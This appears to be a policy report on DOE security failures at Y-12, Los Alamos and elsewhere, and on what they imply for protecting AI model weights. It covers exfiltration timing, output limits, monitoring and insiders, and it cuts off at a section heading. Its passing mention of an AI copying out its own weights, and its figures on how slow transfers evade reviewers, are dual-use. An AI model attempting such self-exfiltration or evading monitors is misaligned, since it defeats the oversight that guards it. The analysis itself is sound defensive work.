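In fiscal year 2007, the contractor earned $2.4 million of the $2.7 million tied to specific security measures, despite the stolen files. That figure alone understates the penalty, because NNSA also gave the contractor a low rating for overall leadership as a direct result of the incident, which lost it 65 percent of a separate award of more than $10 million. GAO's better criticism was about what the security measures rewarded. For 2008, NNSA offered $1.4 million for complying with existing requirements, such as publishing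 policies and maintaining equipment on schedule, but only $30,000 for a plan to modernize security, and it had not told the laboratory what the plan should contain.

Federal staff could not make up for weak incentives. In October 2007, the site office had 13 security employees, which officials said was enough to cover 15 percent of the laboratory's facilities. GAO recommended a long-term security plan backed by meaningful financial incentives. NNSA did not respond directly to the recommendations but pointed to progress already made.

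### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012 and was known as one of the most secure sites in the country. Early on July 28, three protesters broke in, including Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun. The three were Greg Boertje-Obed, Rice and Michael Walli (Oak Ridge Today, 2012).

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes what went wrong:

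1. The protesters cut through three fences around the uranium building and set off several alarms. The guards knew about the alarms at once, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.
2. A fixed camera covering that area had been out of service for about six months. An officer inside the building used a movable camera instead, which the rules did not allow. The camera showed the protesters, but the officer did not notice them.
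3. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
4. The protesters defaced the building and beat on its wall with a hammer. Officers who heard the noise assumed that maintenance workers were making it.
5. An officer arrived by car and stayed in it to take a phone call from a supervisor. He noticed the protesters only when they walked up and "surrendered." He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks.
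6. A supervisor arrived and took control of the protesters, and the site went into lockdown.

The first officer to respond lost his job. POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, called him a scapegoat and credited him with catching the protesters. The inspector general's account is much less favorable to him, but it supports POGO's broader complaint that many other people had failed before he arrived.

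### Broken equipment and two contractors

Federal and contractor managers at Y-12 received a daily list of broken security equipment. DOE required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. The Pantex plant classed its cameras as critical, but Y-12 did not, so Y-12 could put off repairing them. Repairs at Y-12 also fell behind because maintenance workers were busy installing new equipment for an $85 million security upgrade.

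Guards were supposed to fill in for equipment that didn't work, for example by going to look when an alarm sounded. But false alarms were common, and a senior NNSA security official thought the false alarms and the many stopgap measures may have made the guards complacent. Guards often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it.

B&W Y-12 ran the site and its cameras and alarms, while WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. WSI raised many concerns about the new equipment, and a working group from both companies agreed that a number of them were significant for security. B&W's project manager decided that many could wait. After the break-in, NNSA put the guards under the site's operator. Dividing security between two contractors probably made matters worse, but it does not fully explain the failure, since the Nevada site also had a separate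 guard contractor and GAO describes no similar breakdown there.

Federal officials at Y-12 knew about the repair backlog. They told the inspector general that after NNSA adopted contractor assurance systems, they could no longer step in if the contractor had identified a fault and arranged a substitute. One said he had been told to check whether the contractor did the work, not how. NNSA's 2011 policy still called for hands-on oversight of high-risk work such as security, so these officials may have misunderstood the policy or been defending themselves.

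The site office's quarterly reports gave headquarters a much more favorable account. They drew on the contractors' own assessments and described Y-12's guards and equipment as performing well. B&W's assurance system did not track false alarms or repair times until after the break-in, according to a later review by the company.

Two months before the protesters arrived, DOE's independent inspectors had tested the alarms and found that they were highly likely to detect an intruder. Alarms did go off on July 28, so the finding was roughly right, but the inspectors had not tested whether anyone would respond properly.

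An incident a month later raised doubts about other tests. On August 29, an inspector found a copy of a security knowledge test in a guard's patrol car, the night before officers were due to take it. The DOE Office of Inspector General later reported that the officials who had sent the test out for comment had given no detailed instructions for protecting it. Whether the leak came from carelessness or cheating, it would have made the scores worthless if the inspectors had not had the test rewritten.

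Spending more money did not fully solve the equipment problem. The DOE Office of Inspector General examined the problem again three years later in *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes the report's finding that the site had spent more than $50 million on physical security without meeting NNSA's requirement for a comprehensive way to manage and integrate its systems.

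### Oversight before and after the break-in

In May 2014, GAO described the break-in as part of a longer cycle of tightening and relaxing security. NNSA's annual budget for physical security had risen from $360 million in fiscal year 2001 to $728 million in 2008, mainly because of the September 11 attacks. Laboratory officials and others complained that the rules and inspections had become excessive, and DOE and NNSA began to relax them.

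| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2009 | NNSA starts a review of its physical security, partly to find unnecessary costs |
| July 2010 | NNSA replaces two DOE security directives with policies of its own that give contractors more freedom |
| 2010 to April 2012 | DOE's independent inspectors do narrower reviews and issue far fewer formal findings |
| February 2011 | NNSA adopts an oversight policy that relies more on contractors' own information |
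| December 2011 | NNSA tells Y-12 to stop work toward full compliance with DOE's 2008 standard for the attackers a site must be able to resist |
| July 2012 | The protesters reach the uranium building |
| Late 2012 | NNSA cancels planned cuts to Y-12's guards and moves to bring back DOE's directives |
| 2013 | NNSA's headquarters security office starts its own inspections, then winds them down |
| February 2014 | NNSA completes a second reorganization that largely restores the structure it had before the break-in |

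The relaxed rules did have benefits. Livermore let employees leave classified papers out during the workday if the whole area was locked. In 2013, its contractor estimated that this prevented an average of $36.9 million a year in lost productivity. Headquarters also identified about $53 million in possible savings across the sites, though some local officials thought the recommended cuts included essential guard posts.

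Outside experts were also confident. *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Trimble 2013), GAO's testimony to Congress, cites a February 2012 National Research Council report which concluded that safety and security systems at NNSA's laboratories "no longer need special attention." The protesters broke into Y-12 five months later, though Y-12 is a production plant and the council's conclusion did not cover it.

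NNSA's own task force had recommended in 2012 that the agency write a security "road map" before making other changes. NNSA reorganized twice without one, and some of its officials described the period as "chaotic" or "dysfunctional." When GAO repeated the recommendation, NNSA agreed and promised to finish it by the end of 2014. Congress had required a separate plan for maintaining the security equipment at NNSA's sites, which was still unfinished in February 2016, according to *NNSA Still Hasn’t Finished Physical Security Plan* (Schneidmiller, 2016).

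### Did looser oversight cause the break-in?

GAO concluded that parts of the looser approach "likely contributed" to the break-in at Y-12. Decent evidence supports this, since the changes are connected to specific failures that night. Federal officials said the new approach kept them from pressing for repairs, and a camera that the guards needed had been broken for months. After NNSA told Y-12 to plan for less money, the guard company ended its nightly interior patrols and reduced its roving ones. DOE's independent inspectors resumed comprehensive inspections in April 2012 but did none at Y-12 between then and the break-in.

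In March 2012, the DOE office responsible for those inspections had also warned in a draft study that NNSA's new policies gave contractors too much authority. The office wasn't neutral, because it had written the rules that NNSA replaced, but it wasn't writing with hindsight. That month, federal staff at Y-12 watched the contractor test motion sensors by a method that they thought broke the rules. The contractor had approved the method under its new authority, and other NNSA officials at the site decided that the method created no vulnerability.

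NNSA changed its policies at all its sites, but only Y-12 had such a break-in, which is the main evidence against blaming the policy changes alone. A later DOE review found that the risks behind the break-in were concentrated at Y-12, and that security at NNSA's other sites with large amounts of weapons-grade material would probably have prevented a similar one. Some problems at Y-12 were also older than the policy changes or separate from them. NNSA had dropped plans for an extra barrier around the uranium building before the building was finished in 2008, and an officer silenced an alarm without looking outside, which no oversight policy required.

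But the other sites hadn't all loosened to the same degree. Los Alamos declined 5 of the 24 recommendations that headquarters made after reviewing its security spending, partly because they would probably have increased risk. Sandia kept its stricter rule on unattended classified papers. Some field offices kept doing their own inspections, while the one at Y-12 came to rely heavily on the contractor. This fits the view that looser oversight does more damage where a site adopts it fully, although one break-in is very little evidence.

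The Los Alamos theft shows that a site can be poorly overseen without anyone deciding to relax the rules. Federal oversight there was thin in 2006 because the site office was short of staff and inspections were years late. At Y-12, the policy changes probably helped keep equipment broken and patrols few, which gave the protesters more time. The changes don't explain the guards' conduct, and they don't prove that DOE's current plans for fewer federal reviews will lead to a similar failure.

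### SolarWinds and Microsoft SharePoint

In two later computer intrusions, the attackers got in through products that thousands of organizations used. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing networks. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers received the updates, and the intruders went on to explore far fewer networks. Customers normally install a supplier's updates to stay secure, so the best remaining safeguard was noticing unusual activity afterward. The updates had been going out for months before the security company FireEye uncovered the attack in December 2020, while investigating a theft from its own network.

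DOE said a few days later that the malware had reached only business networks and had not affected essential national security functions, including NNSA's. It also said it had disconnected the vulnerable software. Politico reported that officials had found suspicious activity on networks at Sandia, Los Alamos and the NNSA office that transports nuclear weapons and materials. Both accounts can be true, because weapons sites also have business networks. DOE was still investigating when it made its statement and hasn't given a full public account of what the intruders read or copied.

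SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in the version that organizations run on their own servers, before Microsoft released a complete fix. Microsoft said Chinese groups were among the attackers. DOE said the attacks began affecting the department, including NNSA, on July 18. It said they reached "a very small number of systems", partly because the department mostly used Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaws.

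Bloomberg reported at the time that the attackers were not known to have taken any sensitive or classified information from NNSA, which does not mean that they took none. An attacker could also steal a server's cryptographic keys and use them to get back in after the owner installed the fix, unless the owner also replaced the keys. In October 2025, the trade publication CSO reported that intruders had used the SharePoint flaws to get into the Kansas City plant. DOE has not said publicly which systems the attackers reached there or elsewhere, or how long they had access.

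These two cases are therefore much harder to judge than the break-in at Y-12, where the inspector general published a detailed account within about a month. Outsiders can't tell whether DOE's defenses limited the damage or the intruders had other priorities. Some secrecy makes sense, though, since a list of affected systems would help the next attacker.

### Failures that nobody sees

The best-documented failures were the easiest to notice. The protesters at Y-12 wanted attention and stayed at the building until a guard came. Los Alamos learned about its missing files because the police happened to be investigating drugs. A spy or someone copying model weights would try to avoid both kinds of discovery.

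Incident counts have the same problem, because a laboratory can report only the incidents it discovers. Reported security incidents at Los Alamos fell from 18 in 2005 to four in 2007, according to Government Executive's *Los Alamos National Lab improves information security* (2008). The laboratory had made improvements by then, so it may well have had fewer incidents. But without the drug case, its count for 2006 would have left out the most serious theft that year.

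DOE also rarely publishes details of attacks it stopped, so outsiders cannot work out how often its defenses succeed. A handful of known failures over two decades could mean that the sites are usually well protected or that most breaches go undetected.

Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. After a break-in, a camera that has been broken for six months looks like an obvious warning, but other sites may have had cameras out for just as long without incident. The DOE review that compared Y-12 with other sites was useful because it looked for the same weaknesses where nothing had gone wrong.

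## AI models at DOE laboratories and what auditors have examined

In May 2025, OpenAI delivered the weights of o3, then one of its best reasoning models, to DOE's Los Alamos laboratory. The three weapons laboratories have also trained a prototype model of their own, and many AI companies have joined the Genesis Mission, DOE's program to speed up science with AI. None of the GAO or inspector general audits cited here examines how a DOE site protects model weights.

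### OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer

The arrangement began with an agreement in January 2025. *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (OpenAI, 2025) said that OpenAI planned to work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from Livermore and Sandia would share. For the nuclear security work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from staff with security clearances. The announcement did not describe how the weights would be guarded.

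The journalist Joshua Keating visited Los Alamos a year later for Vox. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) describes an OpenAI representative arriving in May 2025 with armed guards and the weights in locked metal briefcases. Van der Weij quotes the passage on the forum LessWrong. Carrying the weights by hand kept them off the internet, and the guards suggest that OpenAI took the risk of theft seriously. But the trip was short, and since then the weights' safety has depended mostly on the laboratory's own controls.

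It isn't clear what kind of network the weights were on at first. On August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 after moving to a classified network "earlier this year." Keating dates the move to August. If that is right, the weights may have spent about three months on a machine that was still open to ordinary scientific research, probably with more users and weaker protection. The laboratory could have kept them in storage until the move, but Keating reports that demand for the new tool was immediately overwhelming.

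Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory stated in these announcements who owns the copy on Venado. OpenAI has never published o3's weights, so it most likely kept ownership and licensed the laboratory to use them. Triad National Security, the contractor that runs Los Alamos, presumably has custody, though OpenAI or Microsoft staff may control some access.

Storing model weights on a classified network does not protect them from every intruder. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate hearing in June that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency, and the agency declined to comment. The article does not show whether the tests included a DOE system or how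 much access the model had at the start.

Venado may run a newer model by now. Los Alamos planned two more AI supercomputers for 2026, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science.

### A model trained by three laboratories

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia spent much of 2025 building a language model called Chandler with money from NNSA. Commercial models often did poorly on questions about NNSA's work because they had never seen the laboratories' data, and the laboratories could not easily share that data even with each other. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes how they used federated learning to get around this:

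1. Each laboratory puts its own data into a common format and keeps it on its own computers.
2. Each trains a copy of the same model on that data.
3. Software sends the updated weights, but not the data, between the laboratories and averages them into a single model.
4. The laboratories receive the averaged weights and start the next round.

This protects the data better than pooling it in one place would, but it exposes the weights more. Three contractors have to hold a copy, and a thief needs to get into only one laboratory. The weights also have to leave each site regularly, so security staff can't treat every large outgoing transfer as a sign of theft. The laboratories do at least have common rules for transferring weights, which they agreed on in a memorandum of understanding.

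Keeping the data in-house doesn't fully protect it either, because a model can memorize passages from its training data and repeat them. The laboratories plan more research on how to prevent this.

NNSA wants to train and regularly retrain models on classified data, and an NNSA official called federated training a critical tool for doing so. Sandia's account of the prototype does not show whether Chandler itself used classified data or ran on classified networks. It also does not cover who owns Chandler, which probably depends on the terms of the three laboratories' contracts.

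### The Genesis Mission

President Trump began the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put DOE in charge of it. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), directs DOE to combine the laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing on a shared platform and to train new models there on federal scientific data.

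The order's security requirements are reasonable. DOE must follow the rules on classified information and supply chains, vet everyone who uses the platform, and set uniform cybersecurity standards for outside partners with access to data or models. It must also write policies on who owns and may license intellectual property the program produces.

But the order's deadlines are mostly for building the platform. DOE had 90 days to find computing resources, 120 days to identify a first set of data and models, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform. The ownership policies and the standards for outside partners have no deadline. DOE must also report to the president every year on six subjects, which include scientific results and partnerships but not security.

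In December 2025, DOE announced agreements with 24 organizations (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The agreements varied in ambition. OpenAI signed a memorandum to "explore opportunities" for more joint work (OpenAI, *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy*, 2025), while Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership that could affect work at all 17 national laboratories.

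A few months later, Salem reported, the president told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. The break doesn't seem to have lasted at DOE. By October 2026, Anthropic was among 11 partners that had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia committed $1 billion of that and OpenAI $200 million. The Genesis Mission had 297 projects in its first year (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*).

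These totals don't reliably show how many companies' weights are at DOE laboratories. Computing credits usually pay for time on a company's own machines, so a researcher can send questions to a model while its weights stay with the company. Most of the projects may therefore never bring a company's weights to a laboratory. However, DOE or its contractors will have to store the models that DOE trains on the new platform.

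The custody arrangements, as far as the public announcements show, are these:

| Model | Owner of the weights | Who holds them | Classified network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | Probably OpenAI | Triad, presumably | Yes, since 2025 |
| Chandler | Not stated | The contractors at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia | Not stated |
| Companies' models used in the Genesis Mission | Presumably the companies | Probably the companies in most cases | Not stated |

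*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the work around a classified network can be the weak point, because laboratories often prepare data, train models and share files with partners in less restricted environments. A spy could also steal valuable data from a partner company without breaking into a weapons laboratory. CSIS doesn't cite a case of this happening at a laboratory, but the risk is plausible, and the Genesis Mission adds many partners.

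CSIS also points out that if a foreign government tries to steal a company's AI model from a weapons laboratory, US officials might mistake the break-in for spying on the nuclear arsenal and respond much more forcefully. The risk of that response could deter some thieves, but the mistake could also turn a commercial theft into a military crisis.

### Unreleased, government-trained and public models

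A laboratory would need different protections for different kinds of models. A company's unreleased model needs the most secrecy, because a thief would gain abilities that nobody outside the company has had time to prepare for. Such a model is also especially valuable to a country that lacks the computing power to train a similar one.

None of the announcements cited here places an unreleased model's weights at a DOE laboratory, but government testing could bring them there. By June 2026, the president had ordered a voluntary program to check the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. The government could run such a program without taking a copy of the weights, because testers can do a lot of testing through a company's own servers.

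OpenAI's customers could already use o3, but not download it, when the briefcases reached Los Alamos. Someone who stole the weights could have escaped OpenAI's restrictions, but would not have gained a capability that was new to the world. The same theft would be worth less today because much better models are available.

A model that the government trains on classified data may not lose its sensitivity in this way. Even if it is small and soon outdated, someone might be able to extract weapons information from it decades later. The laboratory would have to guard the weights, including any copies on old backup disks, for as long as it guards the data. The same would be true of o3 if Los Alamos had trained its copy further on weapons data, though neither OpenAI nor the laboratory mentioned such training in 2025.

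Keeping a laboratory's copy of a model secret achieves nothing if the weights are already public. The main danger is that an intruder replaces the file with an altered one that gives subtly wrong answers. The laboratory can check for this by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one the model's developer published. It still has to protect the questions scientists ask and the answers they get, since either could contain classified information.

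A public model can also become secret through further training. Sandia's lead researcher on Chandler thought that open and commercial models were of limited use to NNSA because they lacked its specialized data. The obvious remedy is to train an open model further on that data. The new file would be about the same size as the original and might have a similar name, but it would need much stronger protection, so someone has to keep track of which data each copy was trained on.

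### The inspector general's warning about AI governance

In its December 2025 report on DOE's biggest management challenges, the DOE Office of Inspector General wrote that DOE "should establish a comprehensive governance framework" for developing and using AI. MeriTalk reported that DOE "lacks" a department-wide framework for AI and cybersecurity, which for AI is somewhat stronger than the inspector general's wording but compatible with it. A DOE official told the inspector general that the department was still writing a plan that would include such a framework.

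The inspector general found that DOE had no central structure for overseeing cybersecurity risks across the department or for collecting and comparing security data in real time. Some sites took direction from their local federal office but not from DOE's chief information officer. Some officials dismissed the chief information officer's efforts as "unfunded mandates" and kept working on local solutions.

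Local solutions are often fine for a system that only one site uses, but they are riskier for a model like Chandler, because strict controls at one laboratory don't protect the copies at the other two. DOE had started an office to combine cybersecurity data from its sites, and an official expected the office to have working dashboards in October 2025. The Genesis Mission order, issued the next month, gives headquarters another reason to set common rules.

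This report is fairly weak evidence about AI security. It is an overview based on the office's other work and did not involve inspecting any AI system. Most of its advice on AI is about organizing data so that models can use it. A separate discussion of intellectual property theft covers research grants, foreign nationals and conflicts of interest, but does not mention model weights. The report lists one earlier audit on AI, about bringing AI into DOE's intelligence work. Judging by its title, that audit was more about slow adoption than theft.

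The report also raises a new question about custody of model weights, because DOE was considering AI data centers on its own land and had identified 16 possible sites in 2025. A company that built and ran one might keep its newest models there, on federal property but not on computers that DOE's contractors operate. DOE would need to specify in the lease who guards the weights and whether federal auditors may check their security.

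### No audit of weight protection found

None of the GAO reports cited here audits DOE's AI models. GAO's 2022 cybersecurity audit covered the weapons laboratories' supercomputers, but only through planning documents, and it came out before OpenAI's model reached Los Alamos. The inspector general's annual tests leave out classified networks, so they would not cover Venado. DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments can examine classified systems and may have examined Venado without a public report, since the results would probably be classified.

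An auditor would first need a list of the weights at each site, with their owners and the rules that apply to them. DOE may have part of this list, because the Genesis Mission order gave it until March 24, 2026, to identify the program's first data and models. But a list made for the program could easily leave out a company's model on a classified machine or a prototype a laboratory trained for itself.

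## Which weaknesses would carry over to guarding model weights

Most of the weaknesses that auditors found at DOE's weapons sites come from how DOE organizes its work and writes its contracts, not from anything nuclear, so they would probably remain if the same sites guarded AI models. The most serious one for model weights is incomplete monitoring, because an intruder with a fast connection could copy a large model in a few hours. In 2022, two of the seven weapons contractors had no written plan for what to check on their systems or how often.

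Some audit findings don't matter for weights, though. A weakness is likely to carry over if it meets three conditions:

- **Evidence:** more than one kind of evidence shows it, such as a review of documents and a test of a network.
- **Cause:** it comes from the organization or its contracts, not from nuclear hardware.
- **Path:** it could plausibly lead to someone stealing or altering the weights.

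| Weakness | Evidence | Cause | Path to the weights | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete monitoring | Several kinds | Organization | Direct | Yes |
| Disputed duties toward subcontractors | Several kinds | Contracts | Direct, if a subcontractor can reach a copy | Yes |
| Split authority over insiders | Several kinds | Organization | Direct | Partly |
| Reliance on self-assessment | Several kinds | Contracts | Indirect | Yes |
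| Slow revision of rules | Several kinds | Organization | Indirect | Yes |
| Requirements without funding | Several kinds | Budgets | Indirect | Probably |
| Poorly protected operational technology | Documents and outside studies | Partly the equipment | Mostly disruption | Partly |
| Unused procurement powers | One kind | Organization | Weak | No |
| Construction overruns | Several kinds | Partly nuclear | Weak | No |
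| Weapon-specific IT | Several kinds | Nuclear hardware | None | No |

### Research on securing weights

RAND (2024) is the usual starting point for judging these paths. The research organization interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and described five levels of security for model weights. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable governments. RAND wrote that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

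A weapons laboratory already attracts foreign intelligence services, so levels 4 and 5 are the relevant ones for an advanced model there. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, has since started to turn level 5 into detailed requirements. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new chip features, so that AI companies could reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

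RAND has also extended its framework to the techniques behind AI models, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The experts consulted for that report thought that attackers of every skill level could readily exploit weaknesses in a defender's staff and procedures. Their view doesn't apply directly to weights, because an idea is easier to leak than a terabyte file. But most of the weaknesses DOE's auditors found were in staff and procedures.

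### Incomplete monitoring

The evidence of weak monitoring is unusually broad. GAO's 2022 audit found that none of the seven contractors had a complete monitoring strategy. KPMG rated none of six DOE sites as effective at continuous monitoring or at preventing data from leaving without permission. GAO's 2009 test of the classified network at Los Alamos found that the laboratory failed to record some activity, and reviewers of the insider threat program found classified networks without user monitoring. Officials mostly blamed a shortage of staff and money, which an AI project could also face.

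RAND's levels require much more than DOE's sites were doing. At level 3, people check samples of the traffic to and from the weights, and software scans for anything unusual. At level 4, nobody can edit the logs, and any communication that doesn't match a known, legitimate pattern sets off an alert. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights where no employee has any reason to open it, although many experts think such decoys don't work.

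Monitoring outgoing traffic does little to protect weights from alteration, since someone who changes the file may send nothing out. To detect changes, a site needs to compare its working copies with a protected original, which requires knowing where all the copies are. Several DOE sites had trouble keeping accurate lists of their hardware and software, which are easier to track than copies of a file.

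### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending that file would take about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, about nine days at 10 megabits per second, and about 93 days at one megabit per second.

A thief may not need the whole file. Models often work tolerably well with each weight stored in half a byte, and part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size. Theft could take even less time than that suggests, because Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an attacker could compress weights far below their normal size.

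| Outgoing data | Time for the full terabyte | Time for a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the file a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the file a year | 100 years | 10 years |

The laboratory can stop a theft before it is complete only if the time between reviews of outgoing traffic, plus the time it takes to respond, is shorter than the transfer. If it needs a day to respond, a weekly review is barely enough to stop a nine-day transfer, which is how long it takes to send the full file at 10 megabits per second, or a tenth of it at one megabit per second. Scheduled reviews by people are too slow to stop anything faster, so the laboratory needs an automatic alarm that cuts the connection.

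This is why the missing schedules at Kansas City and Nevada matter, and why some of DOE's newer deadlines suit other problems better. Under the 2024 insider threat order, local groups must update headquarters on a suspicious case every 30 days. That interval is reasonable for tracking an employee's unexplained wealth, but at 10 megabits per second a thief could send the full file three times between updates.

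Slow transfers help the thief in a different way, by being hard to see. A transfer at one megabit per second uses a thousandth of a gigabit line, so a reviewer who looks only for sudden jumps in traffic would probably miss it. Over a full day it adds up to about 11 gigabytes, which is much easier to notice if someone keeps a running total for each user and machine.

Slow transfers also give reviewers more chances to notice a theft. If each daily check has a 10 percent chance of noticing it, a thief has about a 39 percent chance of completing a nine-day transfer unnoticed, and less than a one in 10,000 chance of completing a 93-day one. But this assumes that the checks are independent. If reviewers don't know that a connection exists, they won't check it on any day of the transfer.

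### Limits on outgoing data

A laboratory can rely less on reviewers by limiting how much data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The limit works best in hardware, such as a cable that can't carry more than a set amount, because an intruder who has taken over the software still can't raise it.

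RAND suggests different limits on outgoing data at different security levels. At level 3, one option is to let researchers run any code on the weights but limit the total output to less than 1 percent of the model's size per year. At level 4, all network connections out of the protected area together may carry perhaps 5 percent a year. At level 5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network in any form, including on disks and paper.

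These limits aren't fully consistent for a one-terabyte model. Fifty gigabytes a month is 60 percent of the file in a year. RAND's example quota of one gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 researchers could add up to the same amount. A site at level 5 would still have to meet the stricter level 4 limit on its network connections, and several people would have to approve anything that left on a disk. But the figures show why someone has to recalculate the limit for each model instead of copying a number from a guideline.

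The strictest limit, one percent of a terabyte per year, allows about 2,500 bits per second, or roughly 50 words of plain text per second. That might be enough for a modest number of researchers asking questions, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that defenders can set stricter limits because text compresses well. But it is far too little for the results of a physics simulation.

A supercomputer such as Venado, which runs simulations as well as an AI model, therefore can't have one low limit for the whole machine. The laboratory would have to keep the weights in a separate part with its own restricted connection. Thiergart and colleagues propose this design and call it a "Weight Enclave." Only tested and approved code can run inside it, and researchers do most of their other work outside.

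Such limits would also conflict with how the three weapons laboratories trained Chandler, their joint model. The laboratories send each other updated weights after every round of training. At one megabit per second, each transfer of a one-terabyte model would take three months. Under the draft standard, the laboratories would have to carry the weights between sites on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

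RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses them. It also recommends that a server send a message only in reply to one it has received, so that a thief can't simply have the server send the file.

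The draft standard requires a hardware limit and regular tests in which someone tries to get data out, but it lets each organization decide how large the limit is and how often to test. A DOE contractor could therefore adopt the standard and still have the gap GAO found at Kansas City and Nevada, where checks were required but no frequency was set.

### Subcontractors with access to the weights

The dispute over subcontractors meets all three conditions fairly easily. Three weapons contractors denied in interviews that they had to check their subcontractors' cybersecurity, and GAO found from DOE's evaluation plans that contractors had little financial reason to do so. Two incidents also involved subcontractors: the ransomware attack on Sol Oriens and the 2006 theft from Los Alamos by a subcontractor's employee.

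AI companies have already lost weights in a similar way. RAND knew of one leak, and possibly a second, that permanently released the weights of a leading model. The models were Meta's, which the company had shared with outside researchers, and Mistral's, which leaked through a customer with early access. Neither leak required an attack on the company's own network.

At level 3, RAND recommends giving no outside service access to the weights and requiring any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the organization itself. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend passing security duties down the supply chain and having organizations examine their suppliers' suppliers. Since 2024, DOE's weapons contractors have had a clear duty to monitor their subcontractors, but they have thousands of subcontractors and limited money.

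Those numbers may overstate the problem for weights. If no subcontractor holds a copy, a laboratory needs to worry mainly about the firms that supply, install or maintain the computers and software around the model. If there are only a few dozen of these firms, the laboratory could check each one properly, even if it could never do so for thousands.

The company that made the model doesn't fit DOE's system very well. OpenAI probably still owns the weights on Venado, so it has reason to check on the laboratory's contractor, while the contractor is supposed to check on any outside staff who work on its systems. Their agreement would need to specify who can inspect whom and who decides if they disagree. DOE's experience with the word "ensure" in its cybersecurity directive suggests that the agreement's wording should be precise.

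### Insiders

There is a strong case that the insider problem would carry over to guarding model weights, but DOE has already changed part of that problem. Reviewers from several organizations criticized the insider threat program's divided leadership, which the inspector general's interviews confirmed. The inquiry into the 2006 theft found that a security officer didn't know what was happening in one of the rooms he covered. According to Defense One (2023), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had named four of the seven unmet standards in its March 2022 memo. GAO still counted those four as unmet 14 months later.

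DOE has since put one official in charge of both the program and the center that collects warnings. That removes the split at headquarters, so the weakness carries over only partly. Information can still fail to pass between a laboratory's personnel office, its local working group and headquarters. This matters because co-workers often notice warning signs. RAND cites a Defense Department report that found that in almost 40 percent of cases in which an employee was convicted of stealing data, people had noticed troubling behavior before the arrest.

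RAND would also reduce the number of people who could steal the weights. At level 3, it suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Its experts disagreed strongly about this. Some thought weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is in the low tens, and others thought such a reduction was unnecessary or impractical. DOE's testers often found people with more access than they needed, and none of the six sites KPMG rated was effective at controlling privileged accounts.

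An AI project adds some new kinds of insider. DOE's training rule for guest researchers applies only to stays of six months or longer, so it may not cover visiting engineers from the model's developer. The model itself could also be an insider. Thiergart and colleagues count an AI that tries to copy out its own weights as a distinct insider threat, but their current draft has no measures specifically for it. A limit on outgoing data would help against both, because it works the same way whoever is sending the data.

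### Contractors that assess themselves

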